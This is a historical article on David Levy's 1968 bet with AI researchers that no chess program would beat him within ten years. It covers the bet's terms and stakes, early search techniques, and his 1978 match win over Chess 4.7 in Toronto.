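# David Levy's 1968 chess bet with John McCarthy and Donald Michie

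## The bet, its terms and its stakes

In August 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, bet the artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years. Two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later bet against Levy too. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program Chess 4.7 in a match in Toronto.

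Levy was 23 in 1968 and taught undergraduates to program at the University of Glasgow. McCarthy, a professor at Stanford, had coined the term "artificial intelligence". Michie had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. He became chairman of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1967, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Donald Michie*. Papert worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kozdrowicki, of the University of California at Davis, helped write COKO, an early tournament chess program.

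Most of the story comes from Levy himself. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, gave a short version. The long one is an interview of September 2005, 37 years after the event, which appeared as the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). The interviewer was the same Monty Newborn, an organiser of computer chess tournaments and a friend of Levy's for over thirty years. Levy was frank about the holes in his memory. When Newborn brought up a match against the Soviet program Kaissa, Levy did not think he had ever played one. (He had, in December 1977.)

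### Titles, ratings and matches

The World Chess Federation, FIDE, awards the titles of grandmaster and, one rank below, International Master. Levy held neither when he made the bet with McCarthy and Michie in August 1968. He became an International Master in 1969, and he told Newborn that the title surprised him. As Scottish champion, he had gone to a zonal tournament in Portugal, an early qualifying stage for the world championship, expecting to finish in the bottom two or three. Players normally needed very high results in three separate tournaments to earn the title, but a special rule gave it at once to anyone who scored two thirds of the points in a zonal. Levy reached that score with a ten-minute draw in the last round against the Yugoslav grandmaster Gligoric, who also needed only a draw.

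A rating puts a number on a player's strength, computed from results. FIDE adopted the Elo system, which the US federation already used, in 1971. Its central idea is that the gap between two ratings predicts how the players will share the points, with a win worth one point and a draw half. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a formula equivalent to this one for a player whose rating is x points above the opponent's:

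expected share of the points = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

Equally rated players should each score half the available points, while a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score a little under 76% of them. On the FIDE scale, Regan puts a "master" at roughly 2200, an International Master at 2400 and a grandmaster at 2500. He gives Levy's 1971 rating as 2380.

American ratings ran higher than international ones, by about 150 points in Levy's estimate. Carnegie-Mellon University's *Chess match* (1977), a press release for a challenge to Levy that spring, appears to mix the two scales. It gives Levy's rating as 2375 and the US rating of the program Chess 4.5 as 2070. Levy's figure is very probably international, since he remembered being rated 2,360 to 2,370 on that scale in 1978. The 305-point gap implies an expected score of about 85% for Levy, but adding 150 points to convert his rating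 to the US scale raises that to about 93%.

A match is a series of games between the same two opponents, won by whoever scores more points. Tournament conditions mean slow play against a clock, as in serious competition, whereas in blitz each player has only minutes for the whole game.

### The evening in Edinburgh

Levy had gone to see Michie because he was thinking of doing a doctorate in chess programming. Michie ran a yearly Machine Intelligence Workshop in Edinburgh and invited Levy to the one in August 1968 to meet people in the field. McCarthy was there too. One evening Michie and Anne McLaren hosted a party with, as Levy put it, alcohol "all over the place".

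Levy and McCarthy were chatting on a sofa when McCarthy asked Levy whether he would like to play chess, and produced a set. Levy thought McCarthy fairly good for someone who did not play in tournaments. Levy won, and McCarthy remarked that Levy might be able to beat him, but that within ten years "there'll be a computer program that can beat you". Levy was the Scottish champion at the time, but he never found out whether McCarthy knew this.

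Levy thought the prediction was nonsense and asked McCarthy if he would like to bet on it. When McCarthy asked how much, Levy said £500, a figure he "plucked out of the air" and did not expect McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called over to Michie and repeated the offer, and Michie asked if he could take half of the bet.

The two versions of this moment differ slightly, most importantly in Michie's part in the bet. In the 1982 text, Michie sits a couple of feet away, joins the argument and agrees to take half of the bet. In 2005, he is about ten feet away, and his eagerness gives McCarthy the "fire and enthusiasm" to accept. Levy came to believe that the bet "really materialized" because Michie was so keen on it. Without him, McCarthy's remark at the party might not have led to a bet.

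### What they agreed, and what they left open

They shook hands on the bet, and Levy told Newborn that it was never put in writing. As the terms are usually stated, Levy would win unless a program beat him in a match under tournament conditions by the end of August 1978.

The ten-year limit and the match format both appear in print before the bet fell due. Carnegie-Mellon wrote in March 1977 that Levy had bet that no computer could beat him "in a chess match" within ten years, and a report in Creative Computing (1977) described the wager in much the same way. The exact deadline is less certain. Levy recalled it as "the end of August", whereas Carnegie-Mellon wrote that he would win if he did not lose "before August of 1978".

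Levy's account of the conversation does not mention a match. As he remembers it, McCarthy called across the room about a bet on "a program that can beat him at chess". Chess Scotland's *New York* (2003) does use the words "lose a match", and it draws on the story as the International Computer Games Association told it while Levy was its president. The nearest thing to a stated term requiring slow play is the phrase "tournament match" in the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*. Probably nobody at the party specified slow play, and Levy, as a tournament player, probably took it for granted.

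Both points later mattered. A player who expects to take three quarters of the points will still lose a game now and then, so a bet on one game is much riskier for the favourite than a bet on a match. Chess 4.5 had beaten Levy at blitz by the spring of 1977, and Chess 4.7 beat him in a slow game in Toronto. Under a literal reading of "a program that can beat him at chess", McCarthy and Michie could have claimed their money on either occasion.

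The handshake left a good deal more open:

- **Length of the match.** The Carnegie-Mellon challenge was to be over two games, as Levy recalled it, and the Toronto match over six.
- **Draws and further attempts.** For its own event Carnegie-Mellon published what it called the rules of the bet: Levy could have a rematch if he lost or tied, and the computer could not have one "this session" if he won. No account of the 1968 evening contains anything like that. It also leaves open how often programs could try, and with enough attempts even a weak challenger may get lucky once.
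- **Who could challenge.** It was Michie, a party to the bet, who invited Levy to play in 1977, but the program was the work of David Slate and Larry Atkin at Northwestern University.
- **Hardware.** Chess 4.5 ran on a Control Data Cyber 176 in Minneapolis, connected to Levy's terminal by telephone. Carnegie-Mellon called it the world's fastest computer. Levy had in effect bet against any machine that anyone could get hold of by 1978.

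The deadline was flexible too. In a February 1979 letter to a computer chess newsletter, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, Levy dated the Toronto match to "last August and September", so it ran past the tenth anniversary of the day he remembered shaking hands on the bet.

### The stakes

Each side risked the same sum. The bet began at £500 and grew to £1,250 as others joined. The dates after 1968 come from Levy, who qualified most of them with "I think".

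| Person | Date | Sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | August 1968 | £250 | |
| Donald Michie | August 1968 | £250 | £500 |
| Seymour Papert | about 1969 | £250 | £750 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | 1971 or later | £250 | £1,000 |
| Donald Michie (increase) | about 1974 | £250 | £1,250 |

Levy earned £895 a year in 1968, so the initial £500 stake was more than half a year's pay. McCarthy and Michie each risked £250, while Levy risked the full £500 himself. By the end, he stood to lose about seventeen months of his 1968 salary.

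Papert joined the bet at another of Michie's workshops, probably the next year's. After a talk on chess, the conversation turned to when computers would play at master level, and Levy found Papert even more dismissive of his view than McCarthy and Michie had been. Papert had not heard of the bet. When Levy described it, Papert said he would bet on five years rather than ten. Levy, who would have won a five-year bet as well, replied that this would be unfair to Papert and offered £250 on the ten-year terms instead. Papert agreed immediately.

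Kozdrowicki joined the bet at one of the Association for Computing Machinery's annual computer chess championships, where Levy was master of ceremonies from 1971. Levy got talking to the COKO programmers, learned that Kozdrowicki was sure Levy would lose, and invited him "to join the club". Then, around 1974, Michie telephoned to ask whether he could double his share to £500, which delighted Levy.

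Michie also wanted a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program that Michie had developed or helped to develop. Levy accepted. He mentioned no separate sum for the side bet, and it presumably lapsed when he won, since it depended on his losing. It does show that Michie intended to work on a winning program himself.

Each latecomer got the same even odds as McCarthy but less time. If one deadline covered everybody, Papert had about nine years, Kozdrowicki had seven at most, and Michie had only about four for his second £250. Levy was not sure how much McCarthy knew about these later bets. McCarthy did know about Papert's, because he and Levy discussed the bet when Levy stayed a night at his house in the summer of 1971.

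### Errors in later accounts

McCarthy predicted that a computer would beat Levy himself. Some retellings name a different opponent, which changes the bet's meaning more than their other mistakes do. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* says McCarthy and Michie predicted that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years, and the IEEE Computer Society describes the bet as one about beating "a world master". Bobby Fischer, world champion from 1972, reached a rating of 2785, and a player with Levy's rating of 2380 could expect to score about 9% of the points against him. Anyone who wrongly predicted a win over Levy was therefore wrong about a much easier target than the world champion.

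Regan names the other party as "Alan Newell", presumably Allen Newell, the AI pioneer at Carnegie-Mellon, but Newell is not among the four people Levy lists. Carnegie-Mellon's press release is further evidence against Newell's involvement, since it names Michie, McCarthy and Papert as parties to the wager, and the university is unlikely to have left out a member of its own faculty. However, the release mistakenly treats all four opponents as having bet in August 1968.

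The money causes the most confusion, perhaps because the number 1,250 occurs twice in the story. Levy and Newborn write that the original £500 was worth $1,250 at the time, and the final total was £1,250. ChessBase has Levy betting £1,250 from the start. Ginger_GM, in *The History of Computer Chess*, turns the dollar figure into "£1250 in today's money". Chess Scotland gives £1,000, leaving out Michie's increase. Dollar figures also vary, from $2,000 in Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) to $3,000 in *Computers and Chess*, which dates the bet to 1968. Both are probably the full £1,250 at different exchange rates. At the official 1968 rate of $2.40 to the pound, £1,250 was exactly $3,000, but only £500 was at stake that year.

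Several accounts also wrongly say that Levy was already an International Master at the time of the party. These include Ginger_GM and *Levy's Bet*, a short text from the Computer History Museum, although the museum also recorded Levy giving the correct date. Carnegie-Mellon correctly wrote in 1977 that Levy "subsequently attained" the title.

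## What each side expected, and why

AI researchers had made a ten-year forecast about chess before 1968, and it had failed. In a banquet address in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, speaking for himself and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The address was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

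The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that the evidence from chess was thin. Simon told the audience that one computer played a fair game of checkers and that several others knew "the rudiments of chess". He based his forecast on these programs and on the speed of research, though he warned that successful programs of this general kind were still very few. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value.

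The predicted deadline for a computer to become world chess champion had passed nine months before the party in Edinburgh. McCarthy allowed another ten years and set a much easier goal, which was for a program to beat Levy.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program builds a tree of possible moves by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. Programmers measure the tree's depth in ply. One ply is a move by one side, so a six-ply search covers three moves by each player.

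The program stops at the chosen depth and scores each end position. The simplest scoring rule adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen about 9. Better rules also count positional factors, such as how many moves each side has available.

The program then works back from the end positions to the current one, assuming that the opponent will always pick the move with the worst score for the program and that the program will pick the move with the best. This gives every move in the current position a value, and the program plays the move with the highest value.

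Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level. It then examines move B, and the first reply it considers wins a knight for the opponent. The program can drop B at once, because B is already worse than A and the opponent's other replies could only make it look worse. Skipping branches like this is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the move that the program chooses. It saves the most work when the program examines the best moves first.

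A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. For a six-ply search, the number of end positions is:

without pruning: 35^6 = 1,838,265,625

with ideal pruning: 2 × 35^3 − 1 = 85,749

Real programs fall somewhere between these figures, since a program that knew the best move in advance would not need to search. Pruning also increases the extra depth a faster computer can reach, because each additional ply multiplies the work by about six on average with ideal pruning, compared with 35 without pruning.

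Even 86,000 positions was a lot for a computer of the 1960s, so programmers limited the search in one of two ways. Brute-force search examines every legal move but looks only a few moves ahead. Selective search uses chess knowledge to pick a few plausible moves at each turn and ignores the rest. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, called these type A and type B, and proposed type B as an improvement on type A.

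A selective search that considers only five moves a turn can, with ideal pruning, look twelve ply ahead by scoring 31,249 end positions. This was attractive because it is twice the depth of the full six-ply search for little more than a third of the work. Selective search also looked like the natural way to imitate strong human players, who seem to consider only a few moves.

The program may discard the right move, and against a master one such mistake can lose the game. A selection rule that keeps the best move 95% of the time would still discard it about twice in a 40-move game, and it would make similar errors about the opponent's replies throughout the search tree.

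### The programs of 1968

Shortly before the bet, Levy had played a program that Alan Kotok and four classmates wrote at MIT between 1959 and 1962. They were students of McCarthy, who suggested that they use alpha-beta pruning. The program took five to twenty minutes per move on an IBM 7090, and Kotok judged that it played like an amateur with about 100 games of experience.

The Kotok program was extremely selective. By default it considered four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at each of the next two and one at each of the last four, which gave at most 48 end positions, eight ply deep. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote a stronger program at MIT, told Kotok decades later that it would have done better to examine the seven best moves for just two ply. That wider search would have taken almost the same effort, with 49 end positions.

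McCarthy had taken the Kotok program with him to Stanford, and in 1966 and 1967 it played a match by telegraph against a program from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The Moscow program, which used brute-force search, won by three points to one after nine months. In 1968 this result was some evidence that brute force might beat chess knowledge, but it was weak evidence because the Kotok program was years out of date.

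Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, was the best reason for optimism. Greenblatt had read a description of the Kotok program on a visit to Stanford in 1965. He was a good chess player, and he gave Mac Hack about fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge. The program became the first to play in human tournaments and the first to earn a rating.

Mac Hack could beat most casual players, but its tournament results were modest. In its first tournament it lost four games and drew the fifth, after the programmers offered a draw to an elderly opponent who may have feared the computer's endgame, which was in fact one of its weaknesses. In February 1967 it had a US rating of 1239. Over four tournaments that year it won three games, drew three and lost twelve, for 25% of the points. One of the wins was against a player rated 1510.

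ChessBase estimates that programs were rated roughly 1400 in 1970. Levy's peak international rating, 2360 in July 1971, converts to about 2510 on the US scale, if his estimate of the difference between the scales is right. Under the rating formula, a player rated 1,110 points lower should score about one point in 600 games. To match Levy's rating by 1978, programs would have had to gain about 140 points a year.

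### The researchers' case

In his account of the party, Levy reports McCarthy's prediction but no argument for it, though a good case could be made. In 1957 computers could play rudimentary chess, and ten years later one was winning tournament games against people. Very few programmers had worked on the problem, and Greenblatt had produced a clear improvement in about two years. Levy's easy win came against a six-year-old program, so it was poor evidence about the best programs of 1968, let alone those of 1978.

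Faster machines would help too. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would be 32 times faster after ten, enough to search almost two ply deeper with ideal pruning. Nobody had yet measured how many rating points an extra ply would bring, so a large gain was possible.

McCarthy did not expect speed alone to be enough to beat Levy. The best evidence is *Towards a New Chess Program*, an August 1971 note from McCarthy's computer files at Stanford. It opens with the bet, stating that to beat Levy in 1978, someone would have to take "a more scientific approach" than any group in that summer's computer championship.

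The note then outlines a design with four levels. Near the current position, the program would plan explicitly, using features of the position to suggest goals and special searches to test whether they were achievable. Below that, it would keep the whole tree available and extend whichever position looked most interesting. The third level would be a more conventional search that scored position as well as pieces. The deepest level would be a very fast search that counted only pieces. The program would also explicitly recognize threats and form plans based on particular arrangements of pieces.

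McCarthy saw a role for fast search, directed by something closer to thought. The note is especially useful because it dates from seven years before the result, before McCarthy had a loss to explain.

McCarthy's interest in chess was also mainly scientific. He later complained that Newborn had ignored work that used chess as a "Drosophila", the fruit fly that geneticists study, because that work was not aimed at tournaments. Such research had trouble finding support. When McCarthy told a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, about a student's program for discovering mating combinations, the manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's funding. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a Usenet post about a dinner conversation, reports that McCarthy grew dissatisfied with the field as programmers put less and less "AI" into their programs.

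There is less to go on for the others:

- **Michie.** Levy thought that Michie, who wanted a side bet on his own program, "obviously had some ideas" for beating him, but did not say what they were. By 1977 Michie had a different reason for hope. Carnegie-Mellon University described him as "buoyed by the success" of Northwestern's program on the Cyber 176.
- **Papert.** His reasons are not on record. His offer to bet on five years shows how confident he was, and he worked at MIT, where Greenblatt had written Mac Hack.
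- **Kozdrowicki.** He knew the difficulties at first hand. Kozdrowicki and Cooper (1973), in *COKO III*, rated their program's play as close to the lower level of a chess club. COKO used selective search, and in its simplest mode it took a fifth of a second of computer time per move. In 1974 the pair published an article called "When will a computer be world chess champion?", a title that treats the matter as one of timing.

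Kozdrowicki was therefore betting that some program would become enormously better than his own, COKO. The number of competitors made this more plausible, since a dozen or more teams entered the yearly championships and any one of them could win the bet for him.

### Levy's case

Levy had played the Kotok program when it was on show at a computing conference in Edinburgh a few weeks before the party. He told the Computer History Museum that he had "dusted it off fairly easily", and he had also watched it play other people. He knew little else about the field. He had heard of an American program that did very badly in a small local tournament, and had read one or two things on a colleague's advice.

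Levy did know chess, however, and his reaction to the prediction was that McCarthy was a great expert with too much faith in his own science, who "just doesn't realize how difficult it is to play chess". As a general argument this is fairly weak, since experts in a game have an obvious motive for thinking it beyond a machine. But Levy was better placed than McCarthy to judge the gap between a decent amateur and a master, which can be hard to see for someone who loses to both.

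Levy could also have pointed to the failed forecast of 1957 and to how quickly the game tree grows. If pruning worked badly, a computer 32 times faster would search less than one ply deeper. Programs already played legal and sometimes sensible chess, but nobody had shown that the same methods would raise their ratings by another thousand points.

In 1973, five years into the bet, Levy wrote that he would clearly win in 1978, and would still win if the period were extended by another ten years. His reason was "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades", or since about the time of Shannon's paper. He was "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn the International Master title before the turn of the century, and he thought the idea of an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction.

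This was a much bolder claim than the bet required, but the recent record supported it. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who was writing a doctoral thesis on chess programming, found almost no gain in the strength of programs between 1968 and 1973 (*Chess as Problem Solving*, 1974). Levy, in *Creative Computing* (1984), put the best programs of 1974 just above 1600, when a master was 2200. Compared with ChessBase's rough figure for 1970, that is a gain of about 50 points a year. At that pace, a program would have caught up with Levy in the early 1990s.

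Levy's memories of the period are not entirely consistent with this. In 2005 he said that programs had improved steadily "year on year", and credited mainly the annual tournaments, where programmers chatted during the games and took home each other's ideas. Perhaps he was thinking mostly of the later 1970s. In a 1979 interview with *Omni* magazine, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he first felt programs were getting somewhere at the 1974 world computer championship in Stockholm, where a game by one of the American programs struck him. That was only a year after his gloomy statement, but he still accepted Michie's extra £250 at about the same time.

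### Northwestern turns to brute force

Levy had not foreseen the shift from selective to brute-force search, which was already under way in 1973. David Slate, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen had written a selective-search program at Northwestern University that won the first three US computer chess championships without losing a game. For the fourth, in August 1973, they entered Chess 4.0, which the Chessprogramming wiki describes as a complete rewrite that used brute-force search instead.

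ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), a newsletter text from that summer, shows how the two approaches compared just before the switch. In it Richard Cichelli, who was writing his own chess program, reported that Northwestern's old Chess 3.6 and Greenblatt's program each examined fewer than 20,000 end positions. Both used elaborate routines to pick plausible moves. TECH, a brute-force program by James Gillogly of Carnegie-Mellon, examined as many as 500,000 end positions. It counted only pieces and spent less than 5% of its time on anything specific to chess.

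With 35 moves a turn, 20,000 end positions allow a full search of at most four ply, even with ideal pruning, and 500,000 allow six. But Chess 3.6 was the champion despite its smaller tree. The evidence up to 1973 therefore still favoured chess knowledge, and Slate and Atkin were abandoning a method that had been winning.

Their old program had become too complicated, according to UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*. This is a practical problem with selective search. Whenever the program overlooks a good move, the programmer adds another rule, and the rules start to interfere with each other. Brute force removes the problem because the program cannot overlook a legal move within its search depth. Chess 4.0 won the championship, and other programmers began to use brute force too.

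Two techniques made the full search practical. With iterative deepening, the program searches to one ply, then two, then three, and uses the best moves from each search to decide what to examine first in the next. This brings alpha-beta pruning closer to its best-case efficiency. A transposition table, which Mac Hack had used earlier, stores positions the program has already examined, so it does not repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

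According to UC Irvine, a later version, Chess 4.5, searched 270 to 600 positions a second on Northwestern's CDC 6400. At the tournament rate of 40 moves in two hours, it had an average of three minutes a move, enough for about 49,000 to 108,000 positions. A six-ply search required 86,000 positions with ideal pruning, so the program could only just complete one on that machine. A faster computer would make the program stronger without any new ideas about chess, and by 1977 Slate and Atkin had the Cyber 176.

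When Carnegie-Mellon announced Levy's match of April 1977, it described the program's techniques as "not so much innovative" as careful refinements of known methods, run on a very fast computer. It compared them to the Concorde, which applied 1940s aerodynamics with a much more powerful engine. Berliner considered the program's tactics grandmaster quality but its long-term planning only mediocre, and gave it about one chance in ten in the match.

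### Where they disagreed

The two sides disagreed most clearly about how fast chess programs would improve. For McCarthy and Michie to win, programs had to gain roughly 140 rating points a year, but in the first half of the bet they gained at most a third of that. Levy expected progress to stay slow. His opponents expected a sudden improvement, either from a new idea or, later on, from a new machine.

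McCarthy and Levy disagreed less about whether strong play needed something like human understanding. McCarthy, in a 1971 note, and Levy, in a 1973 statement, both assumed that existing methods would not produce a master. McCarthy thought researchers could find better ones by 1978, and Levy saw no sign of them. Slate and Atkin broke with this view by building a program that improved mainly because it searched more. The bet did not require the winning program to be intelligent, so McCarthy could have been wrong about how computers would come to play well and still have won.

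## The matches that decided the bet, and the ones that followed

Nobody formally tested the bet for more than eight years. Creative Computing reported that in October 1975 Levy played several programs at once in a Minneapolis hotel, before an audience of several hundred. But he saw no point in a challenge match until 1977, "because none of them were good enough", as the Computer History Museum quotes him.

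Levy's first opponent was Chess 4.5, which he played at Carnegie-Mellon on 1 April 1977. The match was over two games, and Levy would not lose the bet if it was tied, so winning the first game was enough. He won it, and they didn't play the second. On 17 December he also won the first game against Kaissa, the 1974 world computer champion, and again they didn't play the second. By 2005 Levy had forgotten the Kaissa match.

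In August 1978, shortly before the match in Toronto, Levy beat Greenblatt's Mac Hack. He later told Newborn that he had won the first game and that the second "wasn't necessary". According to accounts based on what he wrote in 1978 and 1980, he played both games and won 2–0. That version is probably right, because he wrote those pieces much closer to the event.

### Toronto

Levy played Chess 4.7 in a six-game match at the Canadian National Exhibition, a big annual fair in Toronto, starting on Saturday 26 August 1978. The two main accounts are by J. R. Douglas and Levy himself. Douglas, who helped set up the computer's side, reported on the match in Byte's *Life with Your Computer* (1978). Levy (1978) described it in a Spectator column that November, and again in 2005.

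The exhibition's organisers paid fees to Levy and the programmers, Slate and Atkin. Levy played in a dinner suit, inside a soundproof glass booth next to three bowling lanes and a fencing display. He had expected Slate or Atkin to sit opposite him and make the program's moves, but the organisers brought in a young woman instead. She smiled at him throughout, which he found distracting.

The Cyber 176 stayed in Minnesota, and a telephone line connected it to an electronic chessboard. Magnetic switches under the squares detected Levy's moves, and lights showed him the program's replies. Douglas and a colleague spent most of a week getting the equipment across the border and testing the lines.

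Chess 4.7 had a US rating of 2030 after 31 tournament games, but its speed chess results were at the level of a 2450 player, according to Byte. Levy thought his own rating on the same scale was about 2510. He would therefore be expected to score 94% of the points at tournament speed but only 59% at speed chess under the rating formula.

### Doing nothing, carefully

Levy had worked out how to play against brute-force programs. They were very good at tactics, meaning short sequences of threats and captures, but beyond their search depth they had only a scoring rule to guide them. In 1978 such rules took little account of long-term plans.

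Levy first checked that the program had no trick available within the next three, five or perhaps seven moves. If it had none, he made quiet moves towards a goal so distant that the program could not find it. He described this as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". The program kept choosing whatever scored slightly better in the current position. Every so often it would weaken its pawns or move a piece away from an area Levy meant to attack much later.

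In a paper that The Spectator (1989) quoted before publication, Michie wrote that Levy steered for blocked positions, which leave little room for tactics, and waited until the machine drifted into a position it could not recognise as lost. Michie added that this method did not work against human masters. A master would presumably have carried out a plan while Levy waited.

### The five games

Levy nearly lost the first game by playing too passively. He had White, and by move nine he was retreating a knight to the back row. On move 12 he thought for more than eight minutes, then advanced a pawn to drive away an enemy knight. The program had also been calculating during that time and found a sacrifice. Its knight took a pawn, Levy captured the knight, and the program's queen moved in to attack his king.

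Six moves later the program had a rook and two pawns for a bishop and a knight, and Levy's king was exposed. He said afterwards that he would have resigned immediately against a human master. He played on because he expected to outplay the program in the endgame, where few pieces remain and long-term plans matter more. The program reached the endgame three pawns up but could not win. Levy pushed his own pawns until the program had to give up its rook for one, and the game ended in a draw after 64 moves.

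Byte printed the moves without the players' names and invited readers to guess which side was the machine. The draw surprised most of the experts present, who had predicted that Levy would need only three games. He needed three points from the six games, because a tied match would win him the bet.

Levy won the second game with Black in 37 moves. *Levy versus Chess 1978*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, gives the full scores of all five games, and the score of this one shows the drifting that Michie described. In three consecutive moves the program sent a knight to the edge of the board, brought it back, and then retreated it to the first row. On move 19 it sent its queen away to take a pawn while its king was still in the centre. Four moves later, Levy's queen broke in with check.

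The third game is the best example of a plan that took many moves to work. Levy put a rook behind a blocked line of squares on move 14 and a second rook behind it on move 23. The program opened the line by capturing a pawn on move 29, and on the next move Levy's rook entered the program's half of the board. The program resigned on move 42.

The sequence from the first rook move to the invasion took 16 moves by each player, or 32 ply. To search that far, a program would have had to score about 10^25 end positions even with ideal pruning. Levy did not need to foresee the exact moves. He remembered opening one game of the match with his favourite defence, the Sicilian, with colours reversed and therefore an extra move, and he knew from long experience which endgames suited that formation. He did not say which game, but the third fits well, since both queens were gone by move 20.

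Levy now led 2½–½ and needed only one draw in the remaining three games. He decided to see what would happen if he played the program "at what it does best", so he tried to out-calculate it.

Levy took his opening for the fourth game from Josef Smolij, a local speed player. Levy, Slate and the Control Data staff were staying at the same hotel and spent their nights on Yonge Street, playing chess with Smolij on overturned milk cartons. Smolij charged 50 cents for a lesson in what he called the "Smash-Crash" Gambit. Chess books call it the Latvian or Greco Counter Gambit and describe it as risky to the point of unsoundness. Levy decided to play it only hours before the game.

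The players exchanged queens on move 8, which left Levy a pawn down with his king in the open. He built up an attack with both rooks, but the program exchanged enough pieces to weaken it. On move 47 Levy's king attacked the program's rook while his rook and bishop attacked its bishop. The masters watching, among them the 14-year-old Joel Benjamin, thought the program had to lose one of the two pieces, but it moved the bishop with check to a square from which it also protected the rook. Levy resigned after 56 moves, unable to stop two advancing pawns.

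Byte called this the first win by a machine at master level in tournament play. Smolij complained that the gambit was for use against people.

Levy returned to his do-nothing strategy in the fifth game. His queen moved five times in the first 14 moves and landed on the same square three times. Levy thought most players would find it hard to tell from the moves which side was the International Master. He finished with a short combination that won a knight for a pawn, and the program resigned on move 43. The win gave Levy the match, so the sixth game was not played.

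### The score and the deadline

| Game | Date in 1978 | Levy's colour | Result for Levy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 August | White | Draw | ½–½ |
| 2 | Probably 27 August | Black | Win | 1½–½ |
| 3 | 2 September | White | Win | 2½–½ |
| 4 | Probably 3 September | Black | Loss | 2½–1½ |
| 5 | Probably 4 September | White | Win | 3½–1½ |

Some accounts give the result as 4½–1½ and put the draw in the second game. The recorded moves rule out both. Perhaps somebody counted the unplayed sixth game as a win for Levy, which would make the score 4½–1½. The Computer History Museum's photo caption, *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* (1978), gives the wrong version of the program and dates Levy's win to August.

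According to Byte's dates, the players broke for several days after the second game and resumed on 2 September. If the bet ran to the end of August, as Levy remembered, it expired during the break, when he was ahead and no program had beaten him in a match, so he could have stopped there. But both sides evidently treated the whole match as the test, since Levy wrote that after three games he still needed half a point to win his £1,250.

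The dates also weaken a claim based on a single game. The program won its game in September, so even if the bet had been about losing one slow game, McCarthy and Michie would have needed Levy to accept the extension.

### How much stronger was Levy?

Levy scored 3½ points out of 5, or 70%. Turning the rating formula around gives the gap that would predict such a score:

gap = 400 × log10(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 147 points

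That would put Chess 4.7 at about 2363 on the US scale, far above its tournament rating of 2030. In 2005 Newborn suggested that the program had been 150 to 200 points weaker than Levy. Levy thought the gap was bigger, and had already said "at least 200 points", which would put the program at 2310 or lower. He also agreed when Newborn proposed a rating of about 2000, some 500 points below his own.

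| Basis of the estimate | Program's US rating | Gap | Levy's expected share | Expected points from 5 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament record | 2030 | 480 | 94% | 4.7 |
| Levy's "at least 200 points" | 2310 | 200 | 76% | 3.8 |
| Toronto score | 2363 | 147 | 70% | 3.5 |

Five games are far too few to choose between these, because a single result can change the implied gap so much. If Levy had won the fourth game, he would have scored 90%, implying a gap of 382 points. If the program had instead converted its winning position in the first game, he would have scored 60%, implying a gap of 70 points.

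Levy also played the fourth game as an experiment. He told Newborn that he could probably have won the match 3½–½ by taking no risks, a score that implies a rating gap of 338 points. This is a fair reason to discount the loss, but it doesn't apply to the first game, in which he used his normal method and got a position he would have resigned against a master.

Chess 4.7's tournament rating looks too low as a guide to the match. If the program had won 3% of its games against Levy and drawn 6%, in line with the 94% forecast, it would have scored 1½ points or more in about one five-game match out of 25. Levy also had a method designed for beating programs, which should have helped him do better than the formula predicts. The rating gap was most likely between 147 and 480 points, and the match result cannot narrow that range much further.

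Levy himself came away impressed. The match had been "far more difficult" than he had dreamed possible in 1968, he wrote in November.

### Who paid

In a letter of February 1979, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy reported that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had "paid promptly and with good sportsmanship". Kozdrowicki, by then at the Aerospace Corporation in California, had not paid, and Levy wrote that he had telephoned and written to him several times without a positive response. In 2005 Levy said that Kozdrowicki had "welched". Both statements are Levy's, and Kozdrowicki may have seen the matter differently. Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250, by his own figures.

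McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque. As Levy recalled it, McCarthy did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force. This agrees with his 1971 note.

### New bets, and a defeat

Levy played the Northwestern program again, in its Chess 4.8 version, on 7 February 1979 in an exhibition game for German television in Hamburg. He once more chose a sharp opening and gave up a knight on the fifth move. The game ended in a draw by repetition after 89 moves.

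Levy also beat Slate and the program playing as a team in Detroit. He and Newborn could not agree on whether this was before or after the Toronto match. Levy remembered an easy win and regarded the event as the first example of "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a program's help. Kasparov promoted the idea about twenty years later.

Levy made his next bet with Dan McCracken, who wrote well-known textbooks on FORTRAN programming. McCracken remarked that Levy surely would not make such a bet again. Levy answered that he was good for another five years, and in 1979 they bet $1,000 on it.

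In 1984 Levy played Cray Blitz, which had won the world computer championship the year before. He had retired from competitive chess in 1978, so he trained with a friend, the International Master Danny Kopec. They played a lot of fast games to sharpen Levy's tactics and developed the do-nothing strategy further. Levy thought he won 4–0, though one of the points may have come from a forfeit after a hardware failure.

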